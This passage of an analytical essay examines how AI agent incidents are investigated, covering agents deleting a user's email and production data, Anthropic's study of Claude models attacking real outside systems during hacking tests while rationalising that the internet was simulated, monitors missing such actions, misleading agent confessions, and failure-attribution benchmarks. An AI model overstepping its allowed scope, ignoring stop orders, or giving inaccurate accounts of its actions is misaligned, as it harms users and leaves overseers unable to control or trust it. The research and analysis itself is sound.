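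Amazon is right that the faulty access would have let a person delete the environment too, but access only makes a deletion possible. If the *Financial Times* is right about what Kiro did, the access and the agent's choice each pass the but-for test, because the outage needed both. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. That would be fair if an engineer with the same access and the same problem would probably have deleted the environment as well, but Amazon gives no evidence of this. The critics rely on anonymous sources, and the employee who called the outage foreseeable was blaming people as much as software. The two sides disagree largely about which of the two causes to call "the" cause, and Amazon has an obvious interest in the answer because it sells Kiro to customers.

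The *Financial Times* also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Amazon called the claim that the outage had affected AWS "entirely false", and a spokesperson told GeekWire that the event happened elsewhere in the company.

A similar argument broke out in March 2026 over failures of Amazon's shopping site. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that an internal document had named "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that the phrase was removed before the meeting the document was prepared for. Outsiders cannot tell whether the removal was a correction or a concealment. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that in that incident an engineer had followed bad advice that an agent took from an outdated internal wiki. By Amazon's account, then, a person took the last step, as when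 a user acts on a chatbot's answer.

### An instruction that may have disappeared

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, lost her email in February 2026 much as Nora did, except that Yue had told her agent not to act. She was running OpenClaw, the software behind MJ Rathbun, on a Mac mini. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent was already archiving old mail in some of her accounts when she asked it to "check this inbox too" and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to", but it began deleting. The programmer Simon Willison preserved her posts and a screenshot on his blog (Willison 2026). In his transcription of the screenshot, Yue asks at 6:00 pm what the agent is doing, and by 6:03 she has told it three times to stop. The agent keeps issuing commands, one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". She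 had to run to the computer to stop it.

Excess permission is again part of the explanation, because an agent that could only read this inbox could only have made suggestions. Yue's own explanation, she wrote, was that the instruction had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, during which the agent lost the instruction.

Compaction, which Codex also performs, shortens a prompt that has grown too long. Usually the program has the model summarize the work so far, then replaces the conversation with the summary. If the summary includes "reviewing inbox for mail to delete" but omits "don't act until I tell you to", the instruction is no longer in the prompt, although the user can still see it on her screen.

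Prohibitions seem especially easy to lose when an agent's context is summarized. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, gave agents long programming tasks with three rules against cheating, stated only in the first message. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and by the tenth about two were missing. In real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. An agent can recover its goal and progress by rereading its files, but it can't recover a rule that someone typed only into the chat.

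*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment modelled on Yue's case. An agent was asked to suggest which emails to delete from an inbox, under the rule "don't act until I tell you to". In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, a scripted message told it to continue but didn't authorise any deletion, and it deleted mail in 30 sessions. The compaction summary omitted the rule in 75 sessions, and the agent deleted mail in 28 of those (37%), compared with 2 of the 25 sessions in which the summary kept the rule (8%).

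In a further test, Wang and colleagues repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, but the agent still deleted mail in 13 of 100 sessions. In one of their examples, the summary had dropped the rule and also changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional mail and spam, which may explain why the agent still deleted mail.

This makes Yue's diagnosis plausible but doesn't establish it. Fortune (2026) repeated it, and Huang treats it as settled, but the screenshot shows commands and messages, not the summary. Even without "don't action until I tell you to", the agent still had a request for suggestions, so something must have led it to delete emails instead. The summary might have caused this, as in the experiment. The archiving already under way in her other accounts might also have carried over, since she had asked the agent to check this inbox "too". Yue was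 unsure about another possible cause. Before the incident, she had removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she told a commenter that she might have missed one and called this "the part I haven't figured out yet", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

Agents can also become less likely to follow an instruction that is still in the prompt. *Governance Decay* (2026), a paper on safety rules lost in compaction, cites work by Gamage in which agents followed prohibitions less reliably as conversations grew longer. Gamage attributes this to the model's attention being spread over more text rather than to deletion.

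Compaction also doesn't easily explain why the agent ignored three orders to stop. Those messages were new, so an earlier summary could not have dropped them. Perhaps the program held them back until a running step had finished, or perhaps the model read them and carried on. A log of when each message entered the prompt would show which happened, and the summary would show whether compaction dropped the instruction. Because OpenClaw stores its data on the user's own machine, Yue may well have had both the log and the summary. If the instruction was missing from the summary, restoring it and resampling would show how much its loss mattered.

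### What the agents wrote when asked why

After three of these incidents, the user asked the agent to explain what had happened. Lemkin's agent wrote that it had "panicked" on seeing empty query results and called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part", according to Fortune. Crane's agent began by quoting a rule, "NEVER FUCKING GUESS!", then wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. Crane presents this as a written confession, "the agent on the record". Yue also asked her agent, and her diagnosis is weaker if it rests partly on the agent's answer.

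An agent produces such an answer from its prompt. The prompt contains a record or summary of what the agent did, so the answer can describe events accurately, but the prompt need not contain the agent's reason for acting. Some programs also discard the model's earlier reasoning text, which Salle and colleagues tested as one form of compaction. The model may have some access to what caused its earlier choice, but this procedure does not ensure that the answer uses it. A different model, given the same record and question, could write an equally convincing confession to something it had not done.

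The question is also leading, because a model asked to apologise will usually find something to apologise for. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that Lemkin's agent admitted its error "when pushed", and Goedecke's *Do not yell at the language model* notes that Lemkin later had it write a grovelling letter of apology.

Lemkin's agent had given a different account earlier. Hackaday quotes it as telling him, when he returned to the project, that the database appeared empty and that something must have cleared it since his last visit. It later said that it had broken his rules. It also told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. The "panic" is a doubtful explanation too, because the empty query results might have prompted the destructive command or might have been the first sign that it had already run. Settling the order would require the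 times of the queries and the push, rather than the agent's description of its feelings.

The PocketOS confession is more careful but still overstated. As proof that it had broken its rules, the agent quoted one against destructive "git commands" that the user had not requested. Git is a program for keeping versions of code, and a request to Railway to delete a volume is not a git command. The agent extended the rule by arguing that deleting a volume is worse. That is sensible as ethics, but the written rule did not forbid the deletion. This matters for deciding whether the model disobeyed its instructions or met a case they had not covered. Crane took the confession as an admission that the agent had broken every rule it was given.

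Other parts of the confession are probably true. The agent says that it did not read Railway's documentation and that nobody asked it to delete anything, and a log could confirm both. But agents that skip the documentation usually destroy nothing, so not reading it may have made no difference here. Resampling from just before the deletion, with the documentation in the prompt, would show whether reading it would have changed what the agent did.

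Investigators could test the remark about staging in a similar way, by adding to the prompt that the token also reaches live data. If deletions then became rare, a mistaken guess about the token's reach would be a good explanation of what happened. The log might also contain reasoning, written before the request, in which the agent made that guess. This would be better evidence than a confession, although reasoning written before an action can mislead too.

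## A fully recorded case in which the developer changed its explanation

To find out why an agent had attacked him, Shambaugh would have needed its full log and the model that wrote the post. In 2026, Anthropic investigated seven test runs in which Claude models had entered outside organisations' real computer systems without permission and, in some cases, copied or altered data. As Claude's developer, Anthropic had full logs of everything the models had written and could run the models again under changed conditions. Even so, it published two different explanations within six weeks.

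### What the command left open

All seven runs were capture-the-flag exercises, a standard test of hacking skill in which the player must retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", from a practice network. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 2026) describes the command, which gave the model a fictional scenario and a goal, and stated that the environment was a simulation without internet access. The command did not specify which systems were in scope or limit where the model could look for the flag. The statement about internet access was false because Anthropic and Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had misunderstood each other about how the machines were set up.

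The open connection was a but-for cause, since no model could have reached an outside system without it. The wording of the command is harder to assess. In July Anthropic thought that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet, and that telling them they had internet access might have changed how they treated real systems. It had not yet tested either idea.

### From operational failure to misalignment

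The July report calls the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The harness is the software around a model, and alignment is how well the model's behaviour matches what people want from it. On this account, the models relied on the prompt, mistook real systems for parts of the exercise and attacked them because the exercise required attacks. Anthropic called their mistake arguably reasonable.

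The July report already contained some of the evidence against this account. Claude Mythos 5 had written early in its run that its planned step would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then concluded that the internet was simulated, partly because the computers' clocks gave the year as 2026, which was correct. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real and continued.

In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) revised the explanation. Anthropic concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in biased ways that justified what they were doing, and had recklessly pursued the task even where this could cause harm. It also admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed.

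Anthropic revised its explanation using new experiments on the models and very few new records. A wider search had found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, but the main analysis covers the three incidents from July, whose logs were just as complete then.

The two explanations are partly compatible. Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause and believes that isolated test machines would have prevented the incidents. As with the AWS outage, the result required both access that made the action possible and an agent that used it. Amazon continued to emphasize the access, whereas Anthropic shifted its emphasis to the agent. Because Anthropic sells the model, a fault in it is a more awkward finding than a configuration error, which makes the revised explanation easier to believe. However, Anthropic also designed the experiments and relied heavily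 on other language models to classify the results.

### What the models wrote and left out

Anthropic's main method was to read the chain of thought, the text the models wrote before each action. Opus 4.7 wrote that it had found a real website, but treated the site as part of the exercise because it was reachable from the exercise's network and the company had nearly the same name as the fictional target. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation, and took signs of a real internet as proof of how elaborate the simulation was.

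To see whether Mythos 5 could recognise those signs, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each piece of output from the run, without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be evidence of a real system. In the original run, the model had clearly done so for only 1%. It had described 72% as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. The comparison probably exaggerates the bias a little, because the copies had to answer a direct question, while a model working on a task doesn't need to comment on every output. But that doesn't explain the 72%, where the model did take a position, usually the opposite of the copies' judgement.

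A chain of thought can also omit what drove an action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton et al., 2025) tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. When a hint had changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Those models are old now, but Anthropic found something similar in Opus 4.7. When Anthropic reran key moments of that incident, the model questioned whether it had permission in only 1.5% of reruns, yet later experiments showed that permission strongly affected what it did.

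A model's stated reasons can mislead even a reader who has the whole log. Anthropic uses a language model to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour. This monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it had access to the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning.

Anthropic's second method was to cut off a transcript, insert a question from a person and collect many answers. Shortly after Mythos 5 had committed to its plan, it acknowledged in about 88% of its answers that its actions might affect the real world. By action 250 the figure was about 15%, and it fell almost to zero after the program first compacted the transcript. After the second compaction it rose to about 40%. The evidence the model had gathered hadn't become weaker, so how often it admitted possible harm must have depended on something else as well. It was also about twice as likely to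 admit possible harm, 27% against 13%, when the question described the answer as a private note that operators would not read.

The wording of questions also mattered in other ways. Opus 4.7 answered yes 75% of the time when asked whether it was authorised to access the real company's system. When then asked who exactly had granted that permission, it always conceded that it had none. The second answer is better, but it is poor evidence of what the model considered when it acted, because the follow-up question introduced the thought that had been missing.

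Anthropic showed the old transcripts to the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 and questioned them as if they had written the transcripts. The models admitted bias in nearly every answer, although neither had written them. Even an accurate confession, like parts of the one Crane obtained, therefore need not come from memory.

### Signals inside the models

A language model internally represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers called activations. Anthropic examined these activations with two tools. A natural language autoencoder turns activations into a paragraph describing what they seem to represent. The template lens scores how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word.

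Both tools found hints that Mythos 5 doubted the environment was simulated. Where its reasoning called the environment simulated without hedging, the template lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6% of text positions, compared with 8.2% in similar control passages. The reasoning explicitly mentioned a simulation for 234 actions, and for 44 of these the autoencoder produced a description suggesting a real environment.

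Anthropic regards these results as inconclusive on their own. Autoencoders sometimes produce false descriptions, and some of their descriptions have an innocent reading. For example, the description of the model as "building a justification for continuing" may only summarise the text, which did argue for continuing. An unreleased research model, the third that Anthropic studied in depth, provides a partial control. The autoencoder gave stable signs of rationalisation in only 10 of 210 answers in which that model said it would not attack a real target but continued the task, and gave no reliable sign in answers where the model chose to stop.

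Such readings are also difficult to use as evidence of cause, because the tools read the activations without changing them. They could detect a doubt that had no effect on the action, much as the soldiers in Lewis's example heard the sergeant's order but moved because of the major's.

### Changing the evidence and running the models again

Resampling comes closer to testing causes. Anthropic edited the transcripts at chosen points and ran the models from there, usually with another Claude model imitating the outside systems' replies. The three models responded very differently from one another.

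| Model | Change to the transcript | Result in the reruns |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to its plan | None | Acted outside the test environment in about 45% |
| | Signs that the system was real | About 45% |
| | A plain statement that the system was on the public internet | 0% by the original route, though 22% looked for a simulated alternative |
| Opus 4.7 | None | Engaged with the real site in about 69% |
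| | A record showing that the company had existed for years | About 67% |
| | A notice on the site that access was not permitted | About 23%, nearly all of it only reading |
| | A note from the operator forbidding access | 0% |
| Research model, at the point where it stopped | None | Stopped in 5.5% |
| | The real company made to look fictitious | Stopped in 0% |
| | A neutral sentence at the start of its reasoning | Stopped in 14% |
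| | A sentence there stating that the company was real | Stopped in 100% |

The results for Mythos 5 fit the July explanation badly. When the model saw signs of a real system, the share of reruns in which it wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, yet it acted just as often. If the plan had depended on a sincere belief in the simulation, weakening that belief should have changed how often the model acted. A defender of the July explanation could reply that "might be real" is much weaker than "is real", and that the plain statement did stop the original plan. The results suggest that Mythos 5 carried on for as long as the evidence allowed it to call the internet simulated.

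Further proof that the company was real had no effect on Opus 4.7, which had already accepted this, but clues about authorisation had a large effect. The best explanation for this model is that it assumed without question that anything it could reach was allowed, and the command did not correct that assumption.

Statements about the company in the research model's own reasoning influenced its actions. This matters for the value of chains of thought because it shows that the text can affect what a model does rather than only accompany it. But the neutral sentence also raised the stopping rate, from 5.5% to 14%, so part of an edit's effect may come from the act of editing.

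Anthropic also acknowledges that the imitated replies differ from real ones, and that a model resuming halfway through a transcript may just continue the behaviour it finds there. It says it trusts the chain of thought and the answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience in interpreting them. This preference is odd, since relying on the chain of thought had misled Anthropic in July. Resampling results may be harder to interpret, but they seem to be better evidence of what caused an action.

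### One stop that most reruns did not repeat

In July, the most encouraging part of the story was that the research model had ended its attack without prompting. It had recognised that it was attacking a real company and declared the company out of scope. Anthropic saw a pattern "consistent with more advanced models responding more appropriately", but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

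The reruns show how little one run can reveal about a model. Anthropic restarted the model from the point where it had stopped, let it take up to ten more actions, and saw it stop in about one rerun in eighteen. If the model had kept going in the first run, as it did in most reruns, the July report would have described three models that kept going.

The company's name still helps to explain the stop. No rerun stopped when Anthropic made the company look fictitious, so real details raised the chance of stopping from about zero to 5.5%. On Lewis's looser account of causation, that makes them a cause. But the same details were present in the reruns that carried on, so they can't explain why this run stopped when most others did not. If the reruns reproduced the original conditions well enough, that difference resulted from which tokens the software happened to draw, and there may be no further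 reason.

Anthropic also could not be sure of reproducing the original run by repeating its settings, because a model's output can depend on the hardware and on how busy the server is. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) turned the randomness off and varied the type and number of processors and how many questions the model processed at once. The accuracy of one small reasoning model varied by up to 9%, and the length of its answers by up to 9,000 tokens. An investigator who reruns an agent months later on other machines therefore gets a sample of what the model tends to do, which may differ from the original run even if the prompt is identical.

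The model might still have stopped eventually, despite the low figure. If it had a 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, independently of the others, it would have had a 43% chance of stopping at some point in a hundred actions. But if whatever kept it going in one stretch also kept it going in the next, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

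The same caution applies to the harmful actions. In the unedited reruns that started just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, it acted outside the test environment less than half the time. Recklessness may explain why such an action was likely enough to worry about, but it doesn't explain why it happened on that occasion. The Opus 4.7 incident looks less like chance, because four separate runs made the same mistake about the same company. But investigators found those runs by searching for problems, and the failure rate can't be calculated without knowing how many runs went well.

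### Whether a better command would have prevented it

In July, Anthropic claimed that a clear statement of scope would probably have kept the models off the internet. Its experiments support this fairly well for Opus 4.7, since an operator's note forbidding access ended all engagement with the real site.

For the research model, the more important omission was a way to end the task. Its assigned target had shut down automatically partway through the exercise, so it could not reach its goal. Anthropic changed the instructions to say that the model could end an impossible task, without penalty, if it gave a valid reason. With this change, in reruns from the point where the model discovered that its target was gone, it gave up within four turns every time. The early version of Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had tried to give up eight times, but a fault in the test software kept the session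 going. Anthropic has not studied that incident as closely, but the agent seems to have kept pursuing its command partly because it had no working way to stop.

The claim is weakest for Mythos 5. Anthropic inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when the reminder was the last thing in the prompt, and in 40% when three of the model's own turns came after it. The original run lasted 1,881 actions, so a sentence in the opening prompt could have been far back by the time it mattered. But the reminder was inserted when the model was already close to a harmful action, and the same sentence at the start might have kept it from heading that way.

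A separate incident gives some reason for doubt. In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, ran its own hacking tests on Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately enabled internet access, so a faulty connection can't explain these actions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) adds that some of the exercises mistakenly placed the network needed for the intended solution off limits. In 7 of 10 runs with such instructions, Mythos 5 tried the forbidden route anyway. Writing a limit into the command was therefore not enough to stop the model in these runs, though they don't show how it treats a sensible limit, because the error had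 made the intended solution impossible.

### Replications and the search for a cause in training

Anthropic also built simulated exercises that could be solved only by going outside the stated scope. It reports that Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. The 82% rate makes it hard to dismiss the Mythos 5 incident as a fluke.

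The rates themselves are less informative, because an automated auditor was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour and because every model that took a severely harmful action had said, correctly in this test, that something about its surroundings was fake. The comparison also makes the two newest models look better than it should, since the older Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had lower rates than either, at 21% and 22%. On this test, Mythos 5 looks like an unusually bad model rather than one stage in a steady improvement.

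Anthropic then looked for the origin of the biased reasoning in training and found no single root cause. Its models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and the training process rewards some outcomes. If this had been teaching them to argue their way around rules, they should have done so more often as training went on. Mild forms of the reasoning appeared in roughly 2–4% of the training episodes that Anthropic examined, but did not become more common. In about 0.025% of its episodes, Mythos 5 used a more specific excuse, justifying reckless or dishonest behaviour by saying that a website was simulated, which was true. Anthropic suggests that models trained largely in simulations may tend to assume they are in one when they are unsure.

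Anthropic's staff had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which included early exercises to teach the model to respect boundaries, for example by rewarding it for accepting that a task was impossible. They released the version without these exercises because they found it much more usable and worried that the exercises made the model lazy. Anthropic now considers this a mistake that probably contributed to the model's behaviour. In a later experiment, it took a partly trained version of Mythos 5 and continued its training with a broader set of such exercises. The resulting model averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released Mythos 5.

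That experiment explains part of a tendency, though it does not show that the other version would have behaved well in the run that went wrong. It also connects the result to people who cannot be identified from the log, because they made their choice before anyone gave the model its command.

### What outside investigators have found

The closest thing to an independent check is *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), in which AISI recreated the test from its own incident in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models showed similar results. These findings support the September explanation over the July one, though they come from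 a different set of runs.

AISI and Anthropic disagree about why the newer models do better. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic thinks improved training may have helped, while AISI cannot rule out that the models were careful because they recognised a test. Either could lead to fewer harmful actions in a simulation, so that result doesn't show which explanation is correct.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, agreed to investigate the four incidents independently. Anthropic said in September that METR would have access to transcripts and could question employees, who were free to share confidential information, for an initial eight weeks that the two could extend. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026, but it has published related work. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and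 Barnes, 2026) relied solely on a report that Anthropic had written in August. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) drew on much deeper access but dealt with the speed of Anthropic's research, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Anthropic has released the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check the company's interpretation of what the model wrote. Checking the activations or repeating the resampling would require access to the model.

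## Tests of how well failures can be traced through many steps and agents

Anthropic knew from the start which model had acted and which of its actions did the harm, but when several agents share a job, investigators have to find this out first. One agent may plan, another browse the web and a third write code, and a mistake can pass through all of them before it appears in the result. Researchers call the search for the mistake's origin "failure attribution", and since 2025 they have been testing how well software can do it.

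### Naming the agent and the step

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the task in the form most later work uses. A program receives the log of a failed run and must identify the decisive error by the agent that made it and the step at which it occurred. An error is decisive if correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest counts. Formally, let *Z*(τ) be 1 if run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ(*i*, *t*) be the run τ with agent *i*'s action at step *t* replaced by a correct one. The answer is the pair (*i*, *t*) with the smallest *t* for which *Z*(τ) = 1 and *Z*(τ(*i*, *t*)) = 0.

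This is the but-for test, applied to each step in turn with a correct action as the alternative. Three experts judged what would have happened by reading the logs, without rerunning the agents. The definition also adjusts the steps after the corrected one "to ensure correctness". Read literally, this assumes that the agents make no further mistakes, although a real agent that avoided one mistake might well have made another ten steps later. The assumption makes it easy for an early error to qualify.

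The resulting dataset, Who&When, contains 184 failed attempts by 127 systems to answer research questions. An algorithm assembled the team of agents for 126 of these runs, which have at most ten steps each. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents, and some have 130 steps. The experts spent 84 hours on the labels. They were initially unsure of 15% to 30% of their own labels, then discussed the doubtful cases and agreed on an answer.

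Zhang and colleagues tested three methods, mainly with the language model GPT-4o. The model read the whole log at once, read it one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose the half of the log that seemed to contain the mistake. Reading the whole log at once was the most accurate way to identify the responsible agent, at 53.5%, while going step by step was the most accurate way to identify the mistaken step, at 14.2%. On the longest logs, step accuracy fell almost to zero. Identifying the agent is easier partly because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times, so a method can pick the wrong step and still get the agent right.

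### Higher scores in 2026

Newer methods try to follow an error through the run. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents one called EMFA. It starts at the step where the failure became visible and works back through the steps whose output fed into it. A language model then goes through those steps in forward order and marks where a mistake entered, spread or was corrected. EMFA picks up to four possible sources of the failure and has the model judge which one, if corrected, would have made the run succeed.

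*BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) checks how each agent used the information it received. In the paper's example, code correctly finds that Braintree and Honolulu are the two birthplaces of US presidents farthest apart. The next agent misreads this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ends up in the answer. A diagram of which outputs fed into which steps would connect the wrong answer to the code, although the code was right.

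The table gives the percentage of correct answers on Who&When when the method does not know the right answer to the original research question.

| Method | Hand-built team: agent | Hand-built team: step | Assembled teams: agent | Assembled teams: step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Best of the three 2025 methods in each column | 53.4 | 8.8 | 51.1 | 16.6 |
| EMFA (2026) | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
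| BLADE (2026) | 58.6 | 31.0 | 66.7 | 54.0 |

Another 2026 method, CHIEF, has a slightly better agent score on the assembled teams, 68.8%. On a different set of runs, *ASCon* (2026) reports 81.6% for agents and 63.9% for steps. Scores have risen a lot in about a year, but on the hand-built team, whose runs are mostly longer, the best methods still name the wrong step about two times in three. The leading scores there, 32.8% and 31.0% of 58 runs, differ by one run, so their ranking means little. Neither EMFA nor BLADE has been tried with the strongest models of late 2026, so higher scores may already be possible. However, EMFA did best with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and worse with three newer ones.

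Some published scores are also less impressive when compared with rules that ignore the log's content. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), always naming the last step is right in 12.1% of the hand-built team's runs, which beats all three 2025 methods. Only six of ten published results were clearly better than the best such rule.

The strongest evidence about cause comes from runs to which researchers deliberately added errors. For a larger dataset, Who&When Pro, they inserted one error into a successful run and kept the altered run only if it failed. According to *ReCast* (2026), this produced 12,326 failed runs. The original run shows that the system succeeded without the error, so the but-for test doesn't rely on an expert's guess. But if the researchers ran each version only once, some of the failures may have been due to chance, because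 repeated runs vary so much.

BLADE identified the right step in 80.9% of the Magentic-One runs with an inserted error and 31.0% of those that failed naturally. Length explains part of the difference, because BLADE's accuracy fell to 56.1% on altered runs with more than seven agent steps. Inserted errors may also be easier to spot. Magentic-One records the instructions its lead agent gives, and in 636 of 811 runs the inserted step was the only one that didn't match this record. Guo and colleagues removed the record before testing, but *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) also found giveaway cues in Who&When Pro. Most accident investigators face a harder task than finding one inserted error in an otherwise sound run.

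Even experts often disagree about which steps were to blame for a natural failure. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had three experts mark every step that they thought had led to failure in 289 runs. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, 16.2% were marked by all three and 56.1% by only one. For instance, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another thinks it fine to start by writing code. The paper concludes that many failures have several reasonable explanations, and that language models have scored badly because the tests accept only one.

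That is probably part of the reason. But experts can disagree even when there is a fact about which step mattered. Two experts who disagree about the web search could add it, rerun the agents many times and count the successes. They might still disagree about what the agents should have done, which matters because the definition of a decisive error involves replacing the actual action with a "correct" one.

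### One source for each question

All these tests take the user's request as given and look for a mistake among the agents' steps, so the answer is never the command itself. *Auditing Agent Actions Through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to tracing an action to its origin. Its test gives a program one action, the log of everything before it (including the user's messages and the operator's standing policy) and a question about one aspect of the action. The program must name both the source, which is the point where the basis for that aspect "first becomes operative", and the later steps that carried it forward.

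One action can have several sources, so the source to trace depends on the question being asked. Suppose an airline's AI agent cancels a booking. The rule it followed comes from a line in the airline's policy, while the booking number comes from the customer's message.

The benchmark has 1,396 questions about simulated runs, some from customer service and some from security tests in which planted text is meant to hijack an agent. The questions cover which policy an action was based on, where a value came from, how an earlier failure led to an action, and what led to an unsafe action. GPT-5.6 drafted the reference answers, and people checked and corrected them.

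Liu and colleagues' own system uses three small language models. Each model compares the action taken with an alternative, and the system calculates how strongly each part of the log affects the model's preference between the two. If the three models disagree on the source, a fourth chooses among their leading candidates. The system identified the right source for 64.5% of 1,041 test questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best of the larger models tested, scored 60.4%.

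Results varied widely around these averages. The system found the source of 94.8% of unsafe actions and 85.9% of policy decisions, but of only 41.6% of actions that followed an earlier failure and 36.5% of values. Sonnet found the source of 67.7% of values. In most of its mistakes on values, the system took a later use of a value for its origin. In one run, a shop's agent looked up an old order, found the postcode 77242, used it to change the address on another order and then put it in the customer's account. The system named the change to the order as the source of the postcode, instead of the lookup. In a real investigation, that kind of mistake would put the blame on a step that only passed the value on.

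Even a correct answer shows only where information entered the log, not whether it influenced the model's action. Liu and colleagues say that their traces do not establish causes inside the model or assign responsibility. In one of their experiments, several models searched for the sources in runs where Qwen3.5-9B had been the agent. Two models from another family were much worse than Qwen at reproducing its actions, yet they matched the reference answers better. The benchmark therefore rewards finding where information entered the log. Testing whether that information changed the action calls for resampling.

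Each question in the benchmark has exactly one source. The definition allows more, but Liu and colleagues chose questions narrow enough for a single answer so that they could score the results clearly. Two reviewers checked the answers. They agreed on 97.2% of the 109 questions they both reviewed, but at least one reviewer objected to 246 of the 1,396 answers (17.6%), in every case because another source was also plausible. The reviewers discussed these cases and settled on one answer for each. Without the disputed questions, the system's score rose to 70.4% and Sonnet's to 67.9%.

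Narrow questions help with real cases. At PocketOS, the agent tried to delete something because it hit a credential mismatch. The deletion succeeded because of a token with excessive permissions, which came from an unrelated file. Someone who asked only for "the source" of the deletion would have to choose among the mismatch, the token's permissions, and the file.

However, some narrow questions still have more than one answer. If the email company's standing instruction and Nora's command both told her agent to delete mail like the landlord's, both were bases for the deletion. A rule that selects the point where the basis first became operative would probably pick the company's instruction, because it comes earlier in the prompt, even if the model would have ignored that instruction and acted only on Nora's. The attack on Shambaugh drew on the command to blog, the personality file and the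 rejected code, and no obvious question would single out one of them. In Yue's case, the suspected cause is a sentence missing from the prompt, so a list of the prompt's contents would not include it. The nearest candidate is the summary that may have dropped it.

More than 17.6% of real incidents probably have competing sources, since nobody selects real incidents for having a single answer. An investigator also doesn't know in advance how many sources an incident has, and a method built to name exactly one will name one however many there are.

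### When the log shows only the last agent

Every method so far has used a full log. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the log is incomplete. Agent A delegates a task to agent B. B uses a third-party tool, which calls an outside service and gets sensitive data back. The log records B's call, but not that A requested the work or that the tool was chosen during the run. Someone reading this log can trace the call back only as far as B, although the command came from a person two links earlier.

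Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how much of such a chain a log preserves. Both count back from whoever carried out the action towards the person who started the work, and stop at the first gap.

- Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the log reveals the whole chain.
- Attribution chain depth is the average number of links that the log reveals per action.

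Suppose B takes four actions, and the true chain for each is B, A, user. The log shows all three links for one action but only B for the other three. Attribution completeness is 1/4, and attribution chain depth is (3 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 1.5.

Depth is hard to interpret by itself, because an average of 2 is perfect if every chain has two links and poor if every chain has six. Both measures also require knowing the true chains. A developer can know them in a test, but an investigator who has only the log of an actual incident can't tell how much of it is missing.

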